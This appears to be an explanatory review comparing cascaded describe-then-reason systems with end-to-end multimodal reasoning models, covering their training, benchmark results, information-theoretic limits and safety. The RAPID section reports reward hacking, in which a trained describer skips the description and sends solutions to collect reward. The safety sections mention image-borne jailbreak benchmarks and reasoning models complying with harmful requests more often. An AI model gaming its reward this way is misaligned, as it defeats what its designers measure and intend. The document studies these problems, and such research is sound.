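# Cascaded and end-to-end multimodal reasoning, and what each means for safety

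## Two ways to make a model reason about an image

Multimodal reasoning means working out an answer from text together with another kind of input, such as a photograph, a chart or a recording. Most such systems are built on a large language model, a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A plain language model takes only text, so developers need a way to give it the image. In a cascade, a model called the describer turns the image into text, and a text-only model called the reasoner works from that text alone. An end-to-end model is a single network that takes text and the image itself and produces the answer.

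The choice affects safety as well as accuracy. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and the design may affect whether they still refuse when part of the request is an image. It may also affect whether a system recognises a danger in a photograph, and whether a person can check how it reached its answer.

### The cascade

Suppose someone photographs a saucepan on a lit gas hob. A tea towel hangs beside it, with one corner almost in the flame. The person asks, "Can I leave this for ten minutes?"

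In a cascade, the photograph goes to the describer, usually a fairly small model that accepts images, with an instruction to describe it. The describer might write, "A saucepan on a lit gas hob in a small kitchen, with a striped tea towel hanging to the right." The reasoner then gets this description and the question. The prompt that combines them can be very simple. *Latent-Lens* (2026) tells the text-only model that a vision model looked at the image, pastes in that model's reply, and asks for a short answer based on it.

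Gou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning*, write the arrangement as

$$y = \mathrm{LLM}(P_r(q, O_p))$$

where $y$ is the answer, $q$ the question, $O_p$ the describer's text and $P_r$ the template that combines them. The image does not appear in the formula. It did its work one step earlier, when the describer produced $O_p$. If the description leaves out the distance between cloth and flame, nothing in the reasoner's input distinguishes this photograph from one in which the towel hangs a metre away. The reasoner can guess, or reply that it has too little to go on, but it cannot check.

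The designer chooses what goes into $O_p$. Gou and colleagues tried a general caption, a query-aware description (one written with the user's question in view) and a "tentative solution", which is the describer's own attempt at the answer. A query-aware description of the kitchen would be more likely to mention the gap, but seeing the question also makes the describer more likely to answer it instead of describing the image. For that reason, *Semi-off-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language Slow-Thinking Reasoning* (2025) withholds the question from the captioning model. The describer in *Latent-Lens* gets the question and an instruction to reply in a word or short phrase, so its whole description may be one word. These systems pass on very different amounts of information about the image, so a bad result for one is weak evidence against cascades in general.

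The design is attractive because its parts can be replaced separately. The describer's output is ordinary language, so a developer can switch to a stronger reasoner without retraining anything.

### The end-to-end model

An end-to-end model processes the same photograph differently. *From Perception to Reasoning*, a survey by Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), lists three typical components: an image encoder, a module that connects it to the language model, and the language model itself. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) documents one such model in detail.

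1. The vision encoder divides the photograph into small patches and computes vectors (lists of numbers) that represent what is in them.
2. A connecting layer, here a small two-layer network, compresses each 2×2 block of neighbouring vectors into one vector of the length that the language model uses internally for words.
3. The language model receives these vectors in its input, alongside the vectors for the words of the question, and begins to write.

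The patch vectors from the image enter the context like the embedding (the input vector) of any other token, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes for the previous Qwen model. For every new token, the language model uses attention to compute how much weight to give each earlier position and mixes in information accordingly. The image positions stay available throughout, so a model that has already written three hundred words about simmering times can still draw on the patches where the cloth meets the flame, though whether it does is an empirical question. Qwen3-VL also provides a second route for visual detail by feeding features from three levels of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model.

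The separate encoder is optional. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of open models in which the 12-billion-parameter version has none. It maps patches of 48×48 pixels into the language model's input space with a single matrix multiplication of 35 million parameters, and adds a signal for each patch's position. The larger models in the family use a 550-million-parameter encoder instead.

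End-to-end models also compress images. Qwen3-VL merges each group of four vectors into one, and the Gemma 4 models that keep an encoder limit an image to a fixed number of vectors, from 70 to 1,120 depending on the setting. This compression could also lose the gap between cloth and flame. Unlike a cascade, though, an end-to-end model passes on the image as vectors instead of text. Training can shape these vectors to carry whatever helps the model answer, including information that nobody would put in a sentence, but a person cannot read them.

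### How training adds the reasoning

An end-to-end model of this kind might answer straight away, "Yes, on a low heat." A multimodal reasoning model is an end-to-end model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before answering. The survey by Zhu and colleagues lists some trained with supervised fine-tuning, some with reinforcement learning, and some with both in turn.

Supervised fine-tuning needs worked examples, each with an image, a question, a chain of reasoning and an answer. Training adjusts the network to make each token of the example more probable given everything before it, by minimising

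$$-\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $x$ is the image and question, $y_t$ the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ the network's parameters. The model learns to produce text that resembles the examples.

Reinforcement learning can do without the worked reasoning, provided that a program can check the final answer. The model writes several responses to one question, the program scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable. In one common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization, response $i$ with reward $R_i$ gets the weight

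$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma(R)}$$

where $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma(R)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If one response in four is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. When all four fail there is nothing to prefer. A reward of this sort concerns only the correctness of the answer, so it gives no credit for declining a dangerous request.

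Qwen Team used both methods, and between them had the model learn from a stronger one. For reinforcement learning, they assembled about 30,000 questions, leaving out any image question that a preliminary version of their largest model got wrong in all sixteen attempts. For each model they trained, they then removed the questions that model already solved more than 90% of the time.

The worked examples for fine-tuning often came from a cascade. *Vision-R1* (2025) used one model to write detailed descriptions of images, passed these to DeepSeek-R1, a strong text-only reasoner, and trained an end-to-end model on the resulting chains of thought. *R1-Onevision* (2025) also started from captions. It told the text model to write as if the caption were an image it could see, then had any remaining mention of a description reworded as direct observation. When a model trained on such examples writes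 "The image shows...", it may therefore be following a pattern produced by a system with no access to any image.

Some useful training data contains no images. Qwen Team used only text in the stage where the model learns from a stronger one, and reported better reasoning on both multimodal and text tasks. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) compared two text-only sets of worked examples with two multimodal sets and found that the text-only sets helped more, even on questions about images. Longer, harder examples may explain the gain, since responses averaged about 8,200 tokens in one of the text sets and 820 in one of the multimodal sets. Still, a good part of what a multimodal reasoning model does with an image appears to be text reasoning with image vectors in the context.

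### Designs in between

The two designs differ in what information is available when the answer is written. In a cascade, the reasoner uses only the question $q$ and a description $d$ of the image, so it draws its answer from $p(y \mid q, d)$. A single model that writes a description and then answers still has access to the image $I$, so it draws from $p(y \mid I, q, d)$. Designers have moved away from the plain cascade both by adding to the description and by keeping the image available when the answer is written.

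A system can enlarge $d$ by letting the reasoner ask questions. *ProReason* (2024) was an early system in which the reasoning side seeks visual information. In *SeeingEye* (2025), the text-only model reads a description and then either answers, if it has high confidence, or requests more specific visual information. In the kitchen example, it could ask how far the cloth is from the flame. *Be My Eyes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows up to five turns of conversation, and the describer's replies are the reasoner's only source of visual information. After the conversation, the describer states the final answer. Because the describer has the image, the system is not strictly a cascade.

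*Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025) instead limits its describer to answering simple factual questions about the existence of objects, basic properties, positions, simple activities, written text and counts. A filter rejects all other questions, so it should accept "Is there a cloth next to the flame?" but not "Is this safe?" In a check of 100 random cases, the filter agreed with human labels 86% of the time, so some questions that require judgement presumably still reach the describer. *Clarification as Supervision* (2025) lets the reasoner ask for clarification only during training, to teach the describer what to include. In use, the reasoner gets one description and can't ask follow-up questions.

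The approach that keeps $I$ uses a single model, which describes the image before it answers. *Visionary-R1* (2025) trains a model to write a caption, then its reasoning, then the answer. The model is rewarded for the caption if its own language component can answer the question correctly from the caption alone. Training therefore includes a small cascade, but the finished model still has access to the image. The model in *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) alternates between separately marked blocks of visual recognition and thinking, so it can return to the image partway through its reasoning.

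These systems are better classified by what reaches the reasoning step than by how many networks they use. *Caption This, Reason That* (2025) reports an experiment in which one model captioned images in a separate conversation and then answered questions with those captions in place of the images. This was a cascade even though it used only one network, because the reasoning step received only text. In another condition, the model received the captions along with the images, so it was working end to end with some extra text.

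### The claim that end-to-end models avoid errors and loss

*SafeMLRM* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, April 2025), a study of the safety of multimodal reasoning models, states the common view that such models are end-to-end rather than cascaded and so avoid "compounding errors and modality-specific information loss".

The sentence makes two claims, and one could be true without the other. A compounding error occurs if the describer reports that the towel hangs across the room and the reasoner argues correctly from that false premise. Information can be lost without any mistake, if every word of the description is true but it omits the gap between cloth and flame. Only information loss has much to do with text as a medium. An end-to-end model can also misread a photograph in its opening lines and build on the misreading, so whether the claim about errors is true depends on how often errors happen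 and how often the model recovers from them.

Fang and colleagues offer the remark as motivation, citing four earlier works as examples of the cascaded approach but giving no measurement. Their own experiments compare five multimodal reasoning models, including R1-Onevision, with the base models they were built from, and find that the reasoning models on average comply with harmful requests more often. Every system in the study is end-to-end, so the results cannot show that a cascade would have done worse.

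To test the claim, the cascade and the end-to-end model should use the same language model. Otherwise, the result will mostly reflect differences between the language models. A perfect match is hard to get because multimodal training can change the language model. Qwen Team first train only the connecting layer of Qwen3-VL, then retrain the whole network, so the language model inside it is no longer the text model it began as. Such changes can do harm. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on multimodal data lowered scores on two text-only mathematics tests. One way around the problem is to run the end-to-end model itself on text descriptions, as in the captioning experiment above.

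### How researchers measure safety

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, so lower is safer. The rate depends on who decides what counts as compliance. Fang and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o-mini, rate each response from 0 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful), and they counted a 4 or 5 as a successful attack. Responses that contained a stock refusal phrase automatically received a 0.

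The harmless rate is the share of responses judged safe, so higher is safer. It need not equal 100% minus the attack success rate, because a response rated 3 on the scale above is not a successful attack but is hardly harmless. The abbreviation HR can be confusing because *SafeMLRM* uses it for the harmfulness rating, where higher is less safe. A model that refuses everything would score well on both the harmless rate and the attack success rate.

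Five collections of test cases recur in this research:

- MM-SafetyBench measures whether a model goes along with harmful requests, across 13 scenarios such as illegal activity and hate speech, when an image related to the request accompanies the text.
- FigStep measures whether a model that refuses a harmful request in typed text will comply when the request reaches it through the image.
- JailBreakV measures mainly whether attacks that work on text-only language models also work on models that accept images.
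- SIUO, short for "safe inputs but unsafe output", measures whether a model handles joint harm, meaning danger that can be recognised only when image and text are read together.
- MSSBench measures whether a model responds differently to the same request when the image shows a safe situation and when it shows a dangerous one.

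## How a describe-then-reason cascade works and how well it performs

Text-only language models tend to improve before the end-to-end models built on them do. Putting a newer language model inside an end-to-end model means repeating the training that connects it to images. Gou and colleagues built their cascade, RAPID, to avoid this retraining. It trains only the describer and leaves the reasoner unchanged.

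### What the reasoner receives

The describers in RAPID are Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. These are end-to-end models that could answer the questions themselves. The prompt for a plain caption is "Describe this image in detail." The prompt for a query-aware description adds the user's question and tells the describer twice not to answer it. For a tentative solution, the describer gets only the image and the question, and answers as any end-to-end model would.

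Gou and colleagues first compared these outputs without any training, using the 7-billion-parameter model as the describer. Plain captions led to more correct answers than query-aware descriptions, perhaps because Qwen2.5-VL had been trained far more on ordinary captioning. A plain caption combined with a tentative solution did best. After training, query-aware descriptions did better than plain captions, averaging 53.2% against 51.1% over seven benchmarks, so the final design sends the reasoner a query-aware description and a tentative solution.

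The reasoner's prompt warns that the tentative solution may contain mistakes. It instructs the reasoner to ignore the solution if it does, but to output it if there isn't enough evidence that it is wrong. If the describer answered "Yes, on a low heat" to the question about the saucepan, a reasoner following these instructions would give the same answer unless the description provided enough evidence against it. RAPID is still a cascade, but the text its reasoner receives includes an end-to-end model's answer.

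### Training the describer on the reasoner's answers

A describer trained on ordinary captions has never had to work out which details a reasoner needs. RAPID uses reinforcement learning to teach it, on about 39,000 questions with checkable answers. One round of training goes like this:

1. The describer writes four query-aware descriptions of the same image.
2. A reasoner whose own parameters stay fixed answers the question four times, once from each description. It doesn't get the tentative solution.
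3. A program compares each answer with the correct one and gives description $i$ the reward
$$\hat{R}_i = \mathbb{1}\big(y_{\mathrm{gt}} = \mathrm{parse}(y_i)\big)$$
which is 1 if the answer extracted from the reasoner's response $y_i$ matches the correct answer $y_{\mathrm{gt}}$, and 0 otherwise.
4. Training makes the descriptions with above-average rewards more probable, with the same group-relative weights as in Group Relative Policy Optimization.

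When Gou and colleagues included the tentative solution in step 2 instead of leaving it out, the average was 49.5%, lower than the 50.5% they got without this stage of training. They think the reasoner could rely on the solution and ignore the description, so the reward was a poor measure of the description's quality.

The reward does not directly measure whether a description is true or complete, but the descriptions improved with training. In one example, the describer received a pie chart and a question about what percentage of a school's pupils are in Grade 2. The untrained 3-billion-parameter describer only repeated the question. After training, it listed the number of pupils in each of the five grades, which is all the reasoner needs to calculate the answer. Human annotators compared descriptions for 100 questions and preferred the trained describer's text 62% of the time and the untrained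 describer's 6% of the time.

Training also taught the describer a shortcut. It began solving the problem and sending the reasoner the solution, which could earn the reward without any description. This is reward hacking, meaning behaviour that scores well without doing what the designers wanted. Gou and colleagues responded with a penalty:

$$R_i = \hat{R}_i - \lambda\,\mathbb{1}\big(\hat{R}_i = 1 \wedge \neg\,\mathrm{hasCap}(o_i)\big)$$

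Here $o_i$ is the describer's output, $\lambda$ is 0.1, and $\mathrm{hasCap}$ checks whether the output contains a description. The describer itself performs this check, using a prompt with a few examples. A correct answer reached without a description therefore earns 0.9 instead of 1.

The effect of such a small penalty depends on the other outputs in the group. If all four lead to the right answer and one contains no description, the 0.1 penalty is the only difference between them, and the output without a description gets a weight of about −1.73. If two of the four fail, one succeeds with a description and one succeeds without, the one without still gets about +0.89, compared with +1.10 for the one with a description. The penalty should therefore mostly affect questions that the system already answers reliably. It kept the share of outputs with a description above 95% for the first 150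 training steps, and the average score rose from 52.2% to 53.2%.

Gou and colleagues call the check highly accurate, but it missed about a quarter of the outputs it was meant to catch. In their manual audit of 400 outputs, 19 lacked a valid description, and the check passed five of them. One of the five opened as if to give a description but went straight into deriving the circumference of a circle. The check wrongly rejected only two of the 381 good outputs.

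They also tried penalising any output that contained part of a solution. That rule is hard to apply sensibly, since a good description of a clock face may well give the time, which may be the answer. They report a lower average with this penalty, 51.1%, but I would not rely on that number because the same seven benchmark scores appear in the paper for two other experiments, which suggests a copying error.

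### The scores and what they compare

The seven benchmarks mostly test mathematics, science and logic with images. The average scores, in per cent, were:

| Describer | Describer answering alone, untrained | RAPID | Reasoner in RAPID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 34.6 | 49.2 | Qwen3-8B |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.0 | 53.2 | Qwen3-8B |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.2 | 55.9 | Qwen3-8B |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.2 | 57.4 | GPT-OSS-120B |
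| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 52.8 | 58.0 | GPT-OSS-120B |

The gains vary a lot between benchmarks. With the 7B describer, the score rose from 25.8% to 43.7% on MathVision, which consists of competition mathematics problems, and from 70.3% to 76.1% on MathVista, which includes many charts and diagrams. The 32B describer with Qwen3-8B did not improve on MathVista and fell from 69.0% to 67.8% on MMMU, which has college-level questions from many subjects. Gou and colleagues also put three other end-to-end models into the cascade without training them. All three scored lower on MathVista with either of two reasoners, and gained 13 to 20 points on MathVision. A strong outside reasoner seems to help most on problems where the reasoning is the main difficulty.

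The 11-point rise for the 7B describer has three sources. Adding Qwen3-8B to the untrained describer raises the average from 42.0% to 47.5%. Reinforcement learning on the describer's own solutions raises it to 50.5%, and training on descriptions accounts for the rest. The end-to-end baseline of 42.0% had neither kind of training. The same describer answering alone reached 45.9% after training on solutions and 44.7% after both kinds, so the cascade leads a comparably trained end-to-end model by 7 to 9 points.

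Even this smaller lead doesn't show that text is a better channel for visual information, because the comparison changes the reasoner as well as the channel. Qwen3-8B is newer and reasons better than the language model inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B. End-to-end models built on Qwen3-8B are a fairer comparison, and they score higher than RAPID. Gou and colleagues report averages of 58.6% for Keye-VL-8B and 60.3% for InternVL3.5-8B. RAPID with the same language model reaches 53.2%, or 55.9% with the 32B describer.

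Those two models do not isolate the effect of the channel either, because they were trained on 600 billion and 410 billion tokens. RAPID trained its 7B describer on about 550 million tokens for roughly $250, excluding the earlier training of Qwen2.5-VL. On these figures, the cascade is a cheap way to get about nine-tenths of the performance of an end-to-end model with the same language model.

In another experiment, one trained 7B model averaged 46.1% when it described the image before answering and 44.7% when it answered directly. Describing first may help a little, but the experiment did not test reasoning from text alone, because the image was still available when the model answered.

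### Swapping the reasoner

Gou and colleagues trained the describer with one reasoner, R1-Distilled-7B, but the training also improved results with other reasoners. With the 7B describer, the average was 51.0% with Qwen3-4B, 53.2% with Qwen3-8B and 53.6% with Qwen3-14B.

The last step is small, probably because the describer limits it. The 3B describer with Qwen3-14B reached 50.1%, less than the 7B describer with Qwen3-4B, even though the first pair has about 17 billion parameters in total and the second about 11 billion. Training the reasoner further on the describer's text raised the average only from 53.2% to 53.3%. Adding a few billion parameters to the describer may therefore be a good way to improve this kind of cascade.

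As a reasoner, Qwen3-8B gave better final answers than R1-Distilled-7B, but training with it produced a worse describer. Descriptions averaged 153 tokens after training with Qwen3-8B and 654 after training with R1-Distilled-7B. Gou and colleagues suspect that a stronger reasoner can succeed from a sparse description, so the describer is rewarded even when it leaves details out. This could become a problem if someone later asks about one of the missing details.

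### Letting the models exchange messages

If the reasoner receives only one description, that description has to contain everything it will need. In Be My Eyes, by Huang and colleagues, the describer and reasoner instead hold a conversation. At the start, only the describer has the image and the question. It describes the image and relays the question to the reasoner, which can then ask for details or propose a solution for the describer to check against the image.

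Describers don't do this well without training, so Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, write questions about computer-generated charts and diagrams and then play both describer and reasoner in a conversation. They kept conversations that reached the same answer GPT-4o gave with direct access to the image. They dropped questions that GPT-4o could answer without the image, and questions for which none of up to eight conversations succeeded, usually because the visual information was too complex or abstract to put into words. This left 12,145 questions for training the describer. This selection suits teaching the describer to work with the reasoner, but it removes the cases where text is least adequate.

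The reasoners in the tests were GPT-4o, which received only text, and DeepSeek-R1, which cannot accept images. Scores are percentages. MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU that excludes questions answerable without the image.

| System | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, question only | 48.9 | 29.4 | 30.9 | 28.8 |
| GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as describer | 64.6 | 49.9 | 68.3 | 32.8 |
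| GPT-4o with the image | 68.3 | 56.7 | 65.6 | 36.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, question only | 54.8 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as describer | 67.4 | 57.2 | 72.7 | 48.5 |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that DeepSeek-R1 with a describer beats GPT-4o with the image on three of the four benchmarks. This comparison has the same confound as RAPID, in a more extreme form. On MathVision, DeepSeek-R1 scores 42.6% from the question alone, already above GPT-4o's 36.4% with the image, so about half of its 12-point lead with the describer does not come from visual information.

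The GPT-4o rows are more informative because they are close to a matched comparison. GPT-4o does better with the image than with a description on three benchmarks, by 3.6 to 6.8 points. It does 2.7 points worse with the image on MathVista, even though the image improves its score most on that benchmark when compared with having no visual input. Replacing the describer with InternVL3-8B gave the same pattern. On medical questions, with a specialised describer, GPT-4o again did better with the image, by 4.0 points on MMMU questions and 8.7 points on MMMU-Pro questions.

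Part of this gap may come from the describer, a 7-billion-parameter model that probably misreads images GPT-4o would read correctly. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a weak describer from the effect of replacing images with text. It does show how much performance a developer would have lost by using this cascade instead of GPT-4o's existing image input.

Most of the benefit came from having any description at all, and further conversation added little. When Huang and colleagues limited the describer to one reply, scores with GPT-4o as the reasoner fell by only 0.6 to 1.8 points. Conversation can also mislead the reasoner. In their error analysis on MMMU-Pro, the fourth-largest group is questions that GPT-4o answered correctly with the image but the cascade got wrong, often because of perception or communication errors.

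*SeeingEye* claims a much larger benefit from repeated exchanges. Its describer, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, can use tools to extract text or crop the image. It passes the reasoner, Qwen3-8B, a short structured record with a free-text description, a rating of its own confidence, and a field in which the reasoner can request missing details. The two models can exchange information for up to three rounds. In one example, the question is about an animal on a poster outside a church. The first description mentions the church but no animal. The describer then divides the image into a four-by-four grid, examines the square containing the poster, and adds that the poster shows a person holding a dove.

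On MMMU, *SeeingEye* reports 60.78% for this pair of small models and 51.56% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an end-to-end model with about three times as many parameters. There are good reasons for caution about that lead:

- Taking the best of three runs brings the 32B model to 60.67%, practically a tie, at a similar cost per question (about 1.2 cents).
- Gou and colleagues measured the same 32B model at 69.0% on MMMU, so the baseline in *SeeingEye* may be unusually low.
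- On MIA-Bench, which tests whether a model follows complicated instructions about images, the 32B model wins by 89.6% to 84.1%.

A more serious problem is that *SeeingEye*'s results for repeated exchanges conflict. On the version of MMMU-Pro that puts the question inside the image, it reports 34.21% with one round, 36.84% with two and 44.62% with three. But its main results give the three-round system 33.33% on that test and 44.62% on the standard version. If 33.33% is correct, three rounds did no better than one. For now, the small gains in *Be My Eyes* are better evidence of how much repeated exchanges help.

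Changing the reasoner in *SeeingEye* made a modest difference to scores, as it did in RAPID. On MMMU's development questions, the system scored 52.67% with Qwen3-8B, 54.67% with Qwen3-14B and 54.29% with GPT-4o-mini restricted to text.

### Who uses cascades in late 2026

Developers now offer describers as tools for coding agents, programs in which a language model writes and edits software. *Vision MCP Server* documents one that Z.AI, the company behind the GLM models, offers to its paying subscribers. It connects to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for giving models access to outside tools. The user puts an image in a folder and refers to it by name, the agent calls the tool, and GLM-5.3-Flash processes the image and returns text to the agent. An earlier version used GLM-4.5V, so Z.AI has replaced the describer without changing the arrangement.

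The server offers eight tools, including ones for reading text from screenshots, interpreting charts and describing video. Another tool diagnoses error messages and proposes fixes, so its output is closer to RAPID's tentative solution than to a description. Most clients send an image pasted into the conversation straight to the main model, bypassing the server. *Vision MCP Server* doesn't state that the main model is text-only. If that model accepts images, the tool is a convenience, and the system is a cascade only when the image goes through the tool alone.

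MiniMax, another Chinese developer, documents a similar tool that takes an image and a question about it. *mcp-glm-ocr*, a volunteer-made alternative on PyPI, uses a free GLM model to return text to programs that cannot process images. These pages show that people can use cascades this way, but not how many do.

The need to give text-only open-weight models access to images is shrinking. MiniMax's M3 takes images directly. DeepSeek added image input to its programming interface on 21 August 2026 with an experimental version of V4-Flash, and its guide, *Vision*, now lists image input as a feature of the regular Flash model. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp*, DeepSeek reports 36.5 for the experimental model on ApexBench, a test of agents that work with images, and 26.2 for an earlier V4-Flash. These scores can't serve as a comparison with a cascade because it is not stated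 how the earlier model received the images. The price argument for cascades has also weakened, since DeepSeek bills an image as at most 384 tokens, well below the 654 tokens in an average description from RAPID's training.

Some reasons for using a cascade still apply when the reasoner can take images. *Giving the Most Cost-Effective Reasoning Engine a Pair of Eyes*, a blog post from August 2026, proposes running a 3-billion-parameter describer on a home device and sending only its text to DeepSeek V4. The photographs would stay in the house, and the larger model would run only when the describer reported something unusual. The blogger tested the describer on garage-camera images. In 94.3% of 280 images, it correctly judged whether the door was open. When asked to detect 13 kinds of object, it reported something in 47% of the empty scenes. A reasoner given only the text could not have checked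 those reports against the images.

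## What is lost when an image becomes text

The reasoner in a cascade cannot recover what the description leaves out. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, makes this limit exact, but the limit alone does not determine whether a cascaded or an end-to-end design will give better answers.

### Mutual information and the information surplus

Let $Y$ be the right answer to a question about an image, such as whether a kitchen photograph shows a fire hazard. Entropy, written $H(Y)$, measures in bits how uncertain $Y$ is. A yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers has an entropy of 1 bit. Seeing the image $X$ usually reduces the uncertainty, and mutual information is the average size of the reduction:

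$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

In a cascade, the reasoner receives a description $C$ instead of $X$. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, then gives

$$I(C;Y) \leq I(X;Y)$$

The describer gets all its information about this particular kitchen from the photograph, so its text can't be more informative about the kitchen than the photograph is. This is true however capable the reasoner is. It remains true if the two models exchange messages, because the describer still bases all its replies on the same image.

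The information surplus is the difference between the two sides, $I(X;Y) - I(C;Y)$. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) defines the same quantity for speech, with a recording in place of the image and a transcript in place of the description. A task with a surplus near zero is "text-sufficient". The surplus depends on the describer as well as the task, because a careless description can omit the answer to an easy question.

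Suppose that half of all kitchen photographs show a hazard and that the photograph always settles the matter, so the image carries 1 bit about it. The describer mentions the hazard in 80% of the photographs that have one, and never mentions a hazard that isn't there. Out of 100 photographs:

- 40 descriptions mention a hazard, which leaves no uncertainty.
- 60 descriptions mention none, but 10 of those photographs do show a hazard. The probability of a hazard is therefore 1/6, and the remaining uncertainty is $-\tfrac{1}{6}\log_2\tfrac{1}{6} - \tfrac{5}{6}\log_2\tfrac{5}{6} \approx 0.65$ bits.

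The average remaining uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.65, or 0.39 bits. The description therefore carries about 0.61 bits and the information surplus is 0.39 bits.

The reasoner can still choose how to treat a description that mentions no hazard. If it assumes the kitchen is safe, it is right 90 times in 100 and misses 10 hazards. If it assumes danger, it misses nothing but raises 50 false alarms. Assuming danger is better only if a missed hazard is more than five times as bad as a false alarm. More reasoning can't separate the 10 dangerous kitchens from the 50 safe ones, because nothing in the text distinguishes them.

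### What general descriptions leave out

The two sides of the inequality can be equal. If the describer knows a yes-or-no question and always answers it correctly, the word "yes" or "no" carries all the information the photograph has about the answer, even though the photograph contains millions of bits about other things. A query-aware description can therefore be very short and lose nothing relevant to its question, but it may be useless for the next one.

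A general caption has to serve questions the describer has not seen. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well captions do this, using 657 images and about 50 multiple-choice questions per image. Each describer captioned an image without seeing the questions. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, then answered from the caption, and could reply that the caption didn't contain the answer. For comparison, the describer answered the same questions from the image. The table gives the percentage points lost by using the caption instead of the image.

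| Describer | Shopping pages | Documents | Everyday photographs | Scenes for robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0 | 10.1 | 12.0 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 4.9 | 10.1 | 12.1 | 17.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.8 | 8.5 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 25.0 | 28.7 | 34.1 | 41.8 |

Text preserves product details well, perhaps because much of a shopping page is already text. The losses are larger for photographs and for the robot scenes, which include first-person video and indoor scans. Yang and colleagues attribute the losses in photographs and documents to missed spatial relations, fine-grained attributes and document structure. Missing spatial relations is a problem for recognising danger, which may depend on the distance between a towel and a flame, for example.

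Longer captions helped only up to a point. Increasing the length from about 20 words to about 320 raised scores by 34 points on average, but a further increase to about 470 words added only 0.35 points. When the prompt listed the kinds of information to cover, captions became longer still, and scores fell by 10.8 points compared with the prompt for long captions. Models tended to mention each item on the list without saying much about it. The main difficulty seems to be choosing what to include, which is why seeing the question helps.

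How well a model answers questions from images is also a poor guide to how well it describes them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored about 1 point apart when they had the images, but the scores based on their captions were 17 points apart.

These gaps reflect more than the information surplus, because a different model reads the captions and its mistakes count as losses too. GPT-5 also helped write and check the questions, which may partly explain why it scores close to 98% with the images.

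### What the vision encoder leaves out

An end-to-end model also converts the image $X$ into vectors $Z$ before its language model can use it, and the data-processing inequality gives $I(Z;Y) \leq I(X;Y)$. The information surplus compares the description $C$ with the original image, which no language model receives. The real advantage of an end-to-end model is at most $I(Z;Y) - I(C;Y)$.

When the describer has the same vision encoder and connecting layer as the end-to-end model, this advantage can't be negative, because the describer writes $C$ from $Z$. But a cascade with a better describer could put more information about the image into words than a weaker end-to-end model has in its vectors.

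In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied the connecting layer in three end-to-end models. For each image, they compared vectors to find the most similar other images, once before the connecting layer and once after it. Roughly half of the first set also appeared in the second for LLaVA and Idefics2, but only about a tenth did for Qwen2.5-VL.

In a test of finding pictures of the same bird species, Qwen2.5-VL's success rate for the top result rose from 4.2% before the connecting layer to 10.7% after it, while the rates for LLaVA and Idefics2 fell by about 2 points. The layer cannot have created information about birds, so it must have rearranged existing information into a form that simple comparison could use. The change in Qwen2.5-VL's neighbours therefore does not show that it lost nine-tenths of the information. Li and colleagues note that such a change may be a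 discrepancy between representations rather than a true loss.

They also trained a second network to reconstruct the original vector for each image patch. Patches that the network reconstructed badly helped predict which questions a model would get wrong. In one photograph taken by a blind or partially sighted person, the question was "What is the fifth number?" LLaVA answered "18", and several patches containing the real answer were among the hardest to reconstruct. Small print may therefore be lost even without a captioning step, although a failed reconstruction shows only that this network could not recover the detail.

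### Information that a model can use

Mutual information assumes a receiver with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses encrypted messages to illustrate the problem with this assumption. In principle, the messages contain as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, but a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from them.

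Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the receiver is able to use:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve when it has $X$, and $\varnothing$ means it has no input. The penalty is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the predictor gave to the right answer. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ is limited, processing can increase usable information, as decryption does. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because processing makes existing information easier to use without creating any.

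A description can contain less information than the image vectors and still be more useful to a particular language model. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) found that end-to-end models recalled facts about something only half as well when shown its picture as when given its name. A describer that writes the name would handle part of the task that these models do poorly.

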